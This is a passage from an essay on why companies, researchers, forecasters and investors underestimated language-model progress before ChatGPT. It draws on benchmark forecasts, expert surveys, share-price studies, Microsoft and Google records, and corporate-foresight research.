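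The case for waiting is much weaker for firms that sold what the models could later produce, such as routine translation, advertising copy or answers to homework. The insurer could carry on as before without a language model, but these firms could lose customers to one. In May 2023 Chegg, an American company that sold study help to students, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Suppose a company like this had thought in 2021 that there was a 30% chance of such a competitor, and that \$5 million of preparation would save it \$25 million if done early but only \$10 million if done after the competitor appeared. Preparing early would be worth \$2.5 million on average, against \$1.5 million for waiting. It isn't obvious how the company should have prepared, since it couldn't easily move into another business. But its managers had more reason than almost anyone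 to test GPT-3 on homework questions.

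## Whether AI researchers, forecasters and investors did better

The entertainment and organisational explanations both blame the way executives work. If people who studied AI full time were just as surprised in 2022, executives' habits can explain only part of firms' failure to anticipate the progress. Several groups recorded dated forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so we can check this.

### A contest with prize money

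In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contestants came through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. There were 146 contestants, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a post by the one who finished 70th.

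Two of the four benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from American high-school contests. Computer-science students had scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, and the best AI system in 2021 scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported a result of 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their predictions for the other two benchmarks were better. Progress in recognising actions in videos was a little faster than they expected, and progress in classifying images altered to fool the system was a little slower.

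Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the contestants looked slightly too optimistic on 29 June and far too pessimistic a day later. When progress comes in a single jump, a forecaster can estimate the average pace fairly well and still get a particular year badly wrong. But the contestants had given almost no chance to a jump this large.

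The contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but not the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50%, and Minerva reached that level four years early.

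AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he was surprised the contestants expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. His group had helped create MATH, and at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. The paper that introduced the benchmark, quoted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, warned that scores were rising "very slowly with model size" and that researchers would need better algorithms. This was partly right, since Minerva owed its score to extra training on mathematical text and to writing out its reasoning, as well as to its size, but extending the published trend would still have produced a forecast that was far too low.

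In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The result on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that he had done about as well as Metaculus, a website where thousands of people earn points for accurate forecasts, and better than the Hypermind contestants, who again underestimated MMLU. Two results are too few to prove skill, but he had also published his reasoning, and most of the improvements he had listed did happen. He forgot that bigger models would also learn from more text.

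Steinhardt thinks experts did better in 2023 partly because they were giving formal forecasts, sometimes for money, whereas their 2021 opinions had come from hallway conversations. Some may also have had better information. One forecaster said he skipped a tournament's MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

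Benchmark scores don't readily show what useful work AI can do, so surveys about whole tasks are closer to what a firm needs. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues emailed the 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies. They asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade.

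Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the researchers' forecasts and found them remarkably good. Of the gradable milestones, six came sooner than the median researcher expected and six came later. The median date for the essay milestone was 2023, which Alexander counted as exactly right. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave 2026, because it combined the answers differently and included respondents who were asked the question in another form. The researchers' apparent accuracy therefore depends partly on how their answers are averaged.

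Levermore (2023) graded the same survey for AI Impacts using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. Someone who gave each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance, which also implies about nine, would have scored 0.22. The researchers predicted the overall amount of progress well, but were much less able to predict which areas it would come in. Writing and programming advanced faster than they expected, and games and robots more slowly. For example, they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, but it had not.

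An insurer cared about writing, so a correct forecast of the overall pace would still have misled it.

AI Impacts repeated the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, finishing four months before ChatGPT was released. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers answered, 17% of those contacted. The table uses Alexander's medians and his judges' view of when AI first managed each task.

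| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than it was trained on | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
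| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |

The judges credited ChatGPT with the first five. In the summer of 2022, the median researcher had expected these to take four to ten years. Researchers also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, though a program had already done so in 2019. In all, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

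Researchers did worse in 2022 than in 2016, even though they had seen GPT-3 by then. Alexander suggests that many of them were judging difficulty, so they put a task that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away whether they were asked in 2016 or 2022. If so, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that AI managed the moderately hard tasks about six years later. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the surveys, which is halfway between keeping a fixed date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. Most respondents also specialized in something else, such as computer vision, and answered quickly, with the 2016 survey taking about 12 minutes.

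Some researchers had noticed the progress in language earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel for the first time in 2034. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this around the middle of the century. Zhang and colleagues thought that models like BERT might explain the change.

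Researchers revised their views abruptly after ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year before. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, told the US Senate in 2023 that "I and many others have been surprised" by systems like ChatGPT.

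### Whether the underestimation continued

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI or other subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances they gave to what later happened in AI:

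| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes followed from the same advance in language models, so misjudging them was closer to one mistake than to four. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the amount actually captured. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule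 that extended the current trend.

Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive later said the training had cost more than $100 million.

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. It happened in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's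 AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. One early success cannot refute a 60% forecast, but it came at least a decade before most of these experts would have expected it. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had thought a problem of this kind would take 27 years.

Some of the panel's results are harder to score. Its first report gave a figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, which readers took for a probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the wording after critics pointed out that experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth round, in 2026, was the first to repeat a question from round one, about AI's effect on society by 2040. This lets the institute track how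 the same people change their minds.

Other recent evidence also points to underestimation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, were also too slow. This is one writer's scoring of one period. For an earlier period, an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress.

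*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. Five years of revisions in one direction suggest that they repeatedly reacted too little to new evidence, though one very large surprise could have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues also warn that few long-range forecasts have come due, so there is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

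### People who did expect it

A few people described something like ChatGPT before it existed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as laboratories enlarged them, and that GPT-3 was small compared with what was already affordable. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. In its account of 2022, which fairly describes early 2023, the big laboratories all have models well beyond GPT-3 and tune them to answer questions and chat. People find the chatbots fun but erratic, and do not yet trust them with anything very important.

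Thousands of people wrote about AI's future in those years, so some were bound to be right. Branwen and Kokotajlo deserve more credit than a lucky guesser because both gave a reason, the scaling trend, that turned out to be largely correct. But an executive in 2021 could not easily have told them apart from people who were just as confident in their reasons for expecting driverless lorries.

A larger group changed its mind before ChatGPT. On one popular Metaculus question, users forecast when an AI would be able to pass a school-leaving exam, play a video game and hold a convincing conversation, among other things. The crowd's estimate began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then drifted most of the way back up, for no good reason that Alexander could find. It dropped sharply again around April 2022, when Google published its PaLM results, and hardly changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4.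 One user wrote at the time that progress was "not blocked by theoretical breakthroughs anymore", since Google could now improve its models by spending more on computing power. Another thought the crowd had been far too slow to notice.

These forecasters used only public data, including PaLM's results, and reached their conclusion about seven months before ChatGPT's release. But if their later estimate was about right, the one they had held shortly before was wrong by a couple of decades.

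Some people who had expected fast progress were still surprised by later developments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the recent speed-up at Anthropic "very unexpected". In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's mid-January predictions about the software tasks AI would manage that year already looked too cautious by early March.

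### What share prices did

Investors had more at stake than survey respondents, and they could profit from noticing what executives had missed. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, examined whether investors had noticed it.

They first measured how exposed each listed American company was to the new technology. A language model judged which tasks in a US government database of occupations a tool like ChatGPT could do in half the time or less without losing quality, which gave each occupation an exposure score. They then used online career profiles to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. Suppose the insurer has 400 clerks with 60% of their tasks exposed and 600 other staff with 20% exposed. Its exposure is the average across all its staff, or 36%.

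Eisfeldt and colleagues found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares of the least exposed, or roughly 4 percentage points in total.

A jump like this indicates surprise because a share price already includes what investors expect. If language models would raise a company's value by $V$, and investors think there is a probability $p$ that they will arrive, the price already includes $pV$. When the models arrive, the price rises only by the remainder:

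$\text{jump} = (1-p)V$

If investors had been certain, $p$ would have been 1 and the price would not have moved. But the size of the jump alone doesn't show how surprised they were. A 4% rise could mean that they had seen no chance of a 4% gain, or that they had seen a 50% chance of an 8% gain.

It is also unclear what surprised investors. OpenAI had been selling closely related models for most of 2022, so ChatGPT showed less about what the models could do than about how many people wanted to use them. The demand surprised OpenAI too, its staff told MIT Technology Review a few months later. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the head of the US central bank also signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, which pushed up technology shares and may explain some of the gap.

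Investors were still working out the consequences of ChatGPT months after its release. Shares in Chegg, a study-help company, lost almost half their value in a day in May 2023 after the company warned about ChatGPT, although anyone could have tried the chatbot on a homework question during the previous five months. Microsoft had invested early, putting $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, but few other investors could have bought a stake.

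The direction of the jump shows that investors on average expected companies with many exposed workers to gain, although hardly any of those companies had prepared. Investors apparently did not think that lacking a plan in November 2022 had ruined a typical firm's chances, which fits the view that waiting was sensible. However, Eisfeldt and colleagues found wide differences between companies, even within an industry.

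### What is left for leaders to explain

Almost everyone who recorded a forecast made the same mistake about timing as executives did. In the summer of 2022, the median AI researcher was wrong by four years or more about tasks that ChatGPT would do that autumn. Skilled forecasters with money at stake had missed the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark, and share prices moved when ChatGPT came out, which suggests that investors had not fully expected it either. It would be unreasonable to blame an insurer's board for failing to predict the year. Poor listening and badly designed meetings don't seem necessary to explain that failure, since people with neither problem failed too.

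But the researchers did at least give dates, and the dates were not far off. In 2022 they expected AI to write a good history essay by 2025 and to give good answers to open-ended factual questions by 2027. Both dates fell well within the ten-year office lease that the insurer might have been signing in 2021, so a board that believed the typical researcher would have had reason to pay for a shorter lease. The board would still have been surprised by the speed of progress, but it would have had a plan that it could bring forward.

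The researchers may have made dated forecasts only because someone asked them to. Few published forecasts unprompted, and Steinhardt's colleagues did better once they had to write down a number. No one seems to have asked executives the same questions, and at most firms it was nobody's job to ask a researcher. A board could have read the 2016 survey for free from May 2017, or commissioned its own forecast for about what Steinhardt paid Samotsvety. The predicted dates would probably have been years too late, but they would have given the board a reason to look at the next model.

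## Whether looking harder would have helped

Telling firms to look harder is useful only if they could have learned something by looking. Microsoft and Google could look more closely than almost any other company because they employed leading AI researchers, owned the computers that large models need, and had executives who could read AI papers themselves. Lawsuits have also made public some of Microsoft's internal emails, which record what its leaders thought at the time.

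### Microsoft's first looks at OpenAI

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. The next year Microsoft agreed to sell OpenAI about $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, partly to win a well-known customer from Amazon's cloud business.

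In August 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, mainly to train programs that could beat professional teams at the video game Dota 2. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes emails from the discussion that followed. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers, but he could not tell what research it was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had called one of OpenAI's founders and suspected that the Dota work was meant to show how AI could crush humans. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning graphics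 chips. Microsoft refused the request, and OpenAI went to Google for the computing.

Microsoft therefore had senior people who watched AI through visits and phone calls and reported to the chief executive, but they still did not foresee the rise of language models. There was not much to see in January 2018, because OpenAI did not publish the first GPT model until June and Google did not publish BERT until October. If Microsoft had looked harder at the start of the year, it would mostly have learned more about OpenAI's work on a video game.

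### Six months to copy a published model

Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he wrote to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. Their exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is exhibit DX0680 in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's research group Google Brain while they competed at games. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, takes him to mean DeepMind's work on Go. He may well have meant Dota 2 too, since he had argued with colleagues about it the year before.

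Scott became worried when Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, the bigger version of Google's BERT model. Google had published the design, and at 340 million parameters the model was about one five-hundredth the size of the later GPT-3. Microsoft still needed about six months to train it because its computing systems were not up to the task. By Scott's account, Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott judged Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He wrote that it had very good people, but that its core deep-learning teams were very small and their ambitions had been limited.

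He also had evidence from Google's products. Microsoft regularly measured how well rival search engines answered questions, and Google's score on one measure had just jumped by ten percentage points, which Scott attributed to models like BERT. Google did not announce that it was using BERT in search until that October. By testing regularly, Microsoft had noticed the change about four months before the public heard of it.

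Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and wrote that the email explained "why I want us to do this". That month Scott and Hood asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's 2026 testimony, they warned in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own program would be slow and risky because the company lacked experience and talent. Microsoft also wanted a customer whose heavy use of its cloud service would show what Microsoft needed to build. The board agreed, and the two companies announced the deal in July.

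### What the email supports

The email somewhat supports the view that AI's capabilities were opaque. Anyone could read the BERT paper from October 2018, but Scott seems to have learned more from his engineers' trouble copying the model than from its published scores. But he had this information within eight months of the paper's publication, so it was available to a firm that could afford to try copying the model.

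Scott's case fits the entertainment view less well. He ignored the game-playing contests because he thought they were stunts, which is closer to a hype discount than to enjoying them and then forgetting about them. An expert who dismissed the contests as trivial was right about the games, but overlooked the data centres, chips and software that the laboratories had built to win them and later used to train language models.

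The evidence on organisation is mixed. Microsoft had people watching AI in 2017 and 2018, and they did not help much. But once Scott was alarmed, he could write directly to the chief executive, whose finance chief and board could act within weeks. An equally worried engineer at the insurance company might have had nobody to write to.

Microsoft's record also partly supports waiting. It refused Altman's request in 2018, which saved it from paying for a video-game project, and in 2019 it could still invest on terms that included exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. But it might have lost the chance to invest. Jason Zander, an executive, had worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Waiting worked because OpenAI still needed money in 2019 and because Scott had kept looking.

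Microsoft did not invest in OpenAI because it foresaw ChatGPT. The readable parts of the email are about infrastructure, search and Gmail's sentence completion, and the board memo was about catching up with Google. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of investing in OpenAI. Nadella testified years later that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than the alternatives, but by then he knew how the investment had turned out. GeekWire reported from the courtroom that he also testified the investment could have returned nothing.

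An email Nadella wrote in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, is better evidence of foresight. As he prepared to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to become the more powerful company.) Nadella was already worried about depending on OpenAI, but Microsoft had held a licence to GPT-3 since 2020, so he knew far more about OpenAI's models than the head of an insurance company could.

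All this is weak evidence about firms in general. Redactions cover at least half of the four-page email, and the hidden parts might contain doubts, other options or a discussion of what language models were for. Google submitted the email as a defendant's exhibit, marked "DX", and had an interest in showing that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own choices. Musk's lawyers picked the other documents to support a different case. The two sets of documents agree fairly well, which is somewhat reassuring, but both became public because Microsoft's bet grew valuable enough to fight over in court. A firm that became just as worried in 2019 and spent its money on the wrong laboratory would have left no such exhibits. Microsoft also sold computing power and competed with Google in search, so it had reasons to look closely at AI that most firms lacked.

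### Google already had a chatbot

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-3, in 2017. By 2021 Google's employees could talk to its chatbot, LaMDA, and in 2022 an engineer became famous for believing it was sentient. Yet after ChatGPT came out, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI development, according to New York Times reporting cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

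Google's leaders have since given two explanations, and Brin (2025), a co-founder, gives both in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford. The first is a failure of foresight, since Google did not take the transformer paper very seriously or invest enough in computing power to build bigger models. The second is reluctance, since Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

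Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, puts more weight on reluctance to release products. PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search, latency and Google's $180bn bet* describes an interview in which he argued that Google developed transformers to solve product problems such as translation and immediately used them to improve search. He said that the internal version of LaMDA was considerably more toxic than Google could accept, and that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher bar for releasing products. NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too* quotes him as saying in 2025 that Google's chatbot had not been ready.

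These are accounts by interested people, given three years or more after the event. It is also easier for a chief executive to admit to having been too careful than to not having understood what the company had. Brin's admission of underinvestment is more credible in this respect, since he was president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when the transformer paper appeared. Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, also spoke of caution at the time. They told a staff meeting in December 2022 that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which drew on a CNBC report.

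Google's actions are better evidence of what it foresaw than its leaders' statements, and they show that it was mostly right about what language models could do. It already had PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, when ChatGPT was released. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later and opened it to the public in March 2023. If Google had simply failed to foresee their capabilities, it should have had nothing comparable to GPT-3 and needed years to catch up.

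The worry about reputation was also reasonable. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in November 2022 after three days of criticism. When Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day, though some investors were probably reacting to the impression that Google was behind.

Reluctance doesn't explain the code red, though. If Google had known how much people would want a chatbot and had held its own back for good reasons, it would have had a plan for a rival's release. It apparently had no such plan, so it had failed to foresee the demand. OpenAI's own staff did not expect so many users either. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, the investor Elad Gil described ChatGPT's release as "a little bit of a buried launch".

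Google also had a business to protect. Search and the advertising around it brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. Neither Brin nor Pichai gives this as a reason in these interviews, but it would have been a sensible one, and it depends on a forecast. Let $V$ be the value of a chatbot to Google, $C$ the damage a good chatbot would do to its search business, and $r$ the chance that a rival will soon release one anyway. If a rival is going to do the damage in any case, Google loses nothing extra by going first. Releasing the chatbot is therefore worthwhile if

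$V > (1-r)C$

Suppose $V$ is \$5 billion and $C$ is \$20 billion. If Google thinks there is a 10% chance of a rival chatbot, releasing its own chatbot would cost it \$18 billion of search business on average, so it should hold back. At 80%, the average cost falls to \$4 billion, so it should release. The decision changes at 75%. A firm can therefore have good commercial reasons to hold back a product and still be wrong because it underestimated the chance that a rival would release one.

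More testing would not have helped Google much, since its engineers used LaMDA every day. Google needed to estimate how soon somebody else would release a chatbot and how popular it would be, and to decide what to do when that happened. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, in which successful firms neglect products that their best customers do not yet want, predicts roughly this problem. The insurer's position was easier because a clerk would check each draft before it went out, so a foolish letter would waste a few minutes rather than attract bad press.

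### Foresight units and prediction markets

Some firms have departments for looking ahead, and the best-known evidence that these improve financial results comes from René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018). In 2008, they rated how much foresight about 80 multinational firms needed, based on how complex and changeable each firm's surroundings were. They also rated how well developed each firm's foresight methods were, and called a firm future-prepared if its methods matched its needs. Seven years later, the future-prepared firms had 33% higher profitability than the average and 200% higher growth in stock-market value.

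Measuring foresight first rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, since profits in 2015 cannot have paid for a foresight team in 2008. But earlier profits could have paid for the team, and profitable firms often stay profitable. Good management could also produce both foresight and high profits. Imagine 80 firms, of which 40 are well run and earn a 14% profit margin, while the other 40 earn 4%. Suppose 32 of the well-run firms and 8 of the others have a good foresight team, and the teams achieve nothing. The 40 firms with teams will still earn 12% on average, against 9% for the whole group, which is the same one-third advantage that Rohrbeck and Kum found.

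Foresight teams may still be useful, but it is unclear from this study whether they help or merely do no harm. Randomly assigning teams to some firms would settle the question, but few firms would agree to take part. The study also measured general preparedness, and a firm that was ready for changes in energy prices or regulation might still have ignored GPT-3.

Prediction markets are easier to assess. Employees trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, such as a product launching by June. If a contract that pays \$1 trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 60%. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) compared the markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials company with forecasts by the firms' own experts. The markets were more accurate at all three companies, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Because this measure squares the errors,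 a 25% reduction means the typical error is about 13% smaller. If an expert is typically wrong by 10,000 cars, the market would be wrong by about 8,700.

Reverse causation is much less of a problem here, because the market and the expert forecast the same events. But most of those events were ones the firm already cared about and could check fairly soon, such as sales. A market gives no forecast on a question that nobody has asked, such as when a program would write an acceptable letter. Traders also can't easily know more than outside forecasters. The contestants who predicted scores on the MATH benchmark had money at stake, like the traders, and they were badly wrong.

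Traders in Google's prediction markets were also too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for Google, although the bias shrank as they gained experience. If Google had run a market in 2022 on whether a competitor's chatbot would reach a million users before its own did, this bias would have lowered the price and so weakened any warning the market gave.

Schwarz and Kleine's *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* reports a 2025 survey of 400 senior executives at companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. Of these companies, 42% had a foresight unit with its own staff and budget, and 36% left the work to existing departments, where it competed with other tasks. The companies used foresight more for setting goals (81%) than for long-term strategic planning (43%).

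Schwarz and Kleine work at a foresight institute, so they have a stake in the subject, and their survey contains no data on performance. Nearly all respondents agreed that foresight helps firms understand customers' needs (98%) and find new customers (99%). Such near-unanimity suggests that respondents were being polite. The figures on who does the foresight work are probably more reliable, because respondents can observe this.

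Schwarz and Kleine recommend looking further ahead, since only 1.2% of the companies plan for more than ten years. Doing so would not have helped firms much in anticipating language models, because about 64% plan three to ten years ahead, and in 2018 ChatGPT was only four years away. It is more worrying that two-thirds of the companies rated themselves highly at using foresight produced inside the firm. An insurer's own staff, for example, were unlikely to tell it about a laboratory in San Francisco unless somebody had asked them to look there.

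### Choosing a method to fit the cause

If firms failed because AI's capabilities were opaque, a foresight department would have had trouble with the published numbers too. Testing the models on the firm's own work is a better remedy. Microsoft learned more from copying one model and from its regular search measurements than from its visit to OpenAI, and the insurer could have done something similar on a small scale with its 20 made-up claims.

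If the problem was inattention, testing alone would not have been enough. The insurer also needed a named person to run the trials and a written rule, set beforehand, for what result would bring the subject to the board. Without the rule, a gradual improvement may never seem important enough to mention. The number of good drafts might rise from two to five to nine over three trials, and each time the person in charge could reasonably decide to wait for the next trial.

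In the earlier example, the program saves time if more than half of its drafts are acceptable. The board could therefore ask for a report whenever 11 or more of the 20 drafts are acceptable. The table shows the chance of getting at least 11 acceptable drafts at different levels of the program's true ability.

| True share of acceptable drafts | Chance that at least 11 of 20 are acceptable |
|---|---|
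| 20% | 0.1% |
| 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 90% | almost 100% |

Twenty letters are enough to tell a poor program from a good one, though not to judge a borderline case. If the insurer ran six trials of programs that really produced acceptable drafts 35% of the time, it would have about a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm would lead only to a larger trial and an unnecessary item on the board's agenda, which is worth accepting for a 95% chance of noticing a program at 70%. Measuring the speed of progress takes more letters. A rise from 2 acceptable drafts in 20 to 7 in 20 could still be luck, but a rise from 10 in 100 to 35 in 100 almost certainly would not be.

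Events can also trigger trials. The insurer might have decided in 2020 to run a trial whenever OpenAI opened its models to more customers or changed the default model. It would then have tested GPT-3 in November 2021, when the waiting list ended, and again in January 2022, when the tuned models became the default. Those models might still have failed on claims letters, but the person in charge would have had a set of graded letters and some experience with the models ten months before ChatGPT.

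The case for triggers rests on arithmetic like this and on studies of individuals, not on comparisons between firms. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". People who made such plans were considerably more likely to reach their goals than people who only intended to. A board differs from an individual, and it can ignore its own rule, though a director who wants to ignore it at least has to give a reason.

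A written rule would also help boards that treat AI as entertainment. Before inviting a speaker, the directors could write down one decision that the talk might change, such as the length of an office lease, and what they would need to hear to change it.

A board that has chosen to wait also needs a trigger for when to stop waiting. Google could have set a different kind of trigger by deciding in 2021 to release a limited version of LaMDA within a month of any rival's chatbot reaching a million users. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its launch.

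## How the miss compares with other forecasting failures

A written rule that brings a warning to the board helps only if the board can act sensibly on the warning. Polaroid and Kodak, the best-known casualties of digital photography, had decades of warning and employed people to study it, so they are a good test of the view that firms fail because nobody is monitoring new technology.

### Companies that saw the change coming

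Polaroid sold instant cameras and made most of its money on the film. It began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 about 42% of its research spending went to digital imaging. Its engineers had a working high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but the company did not sell one until 1996, and it went bankrupt in 2001. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) argues that managers' beliefs steered the company's search for a response. Polaroid's senior managers willingly funded research but were convinced that the profit in photography came from film, so a camera without film made little sense to them as a business.

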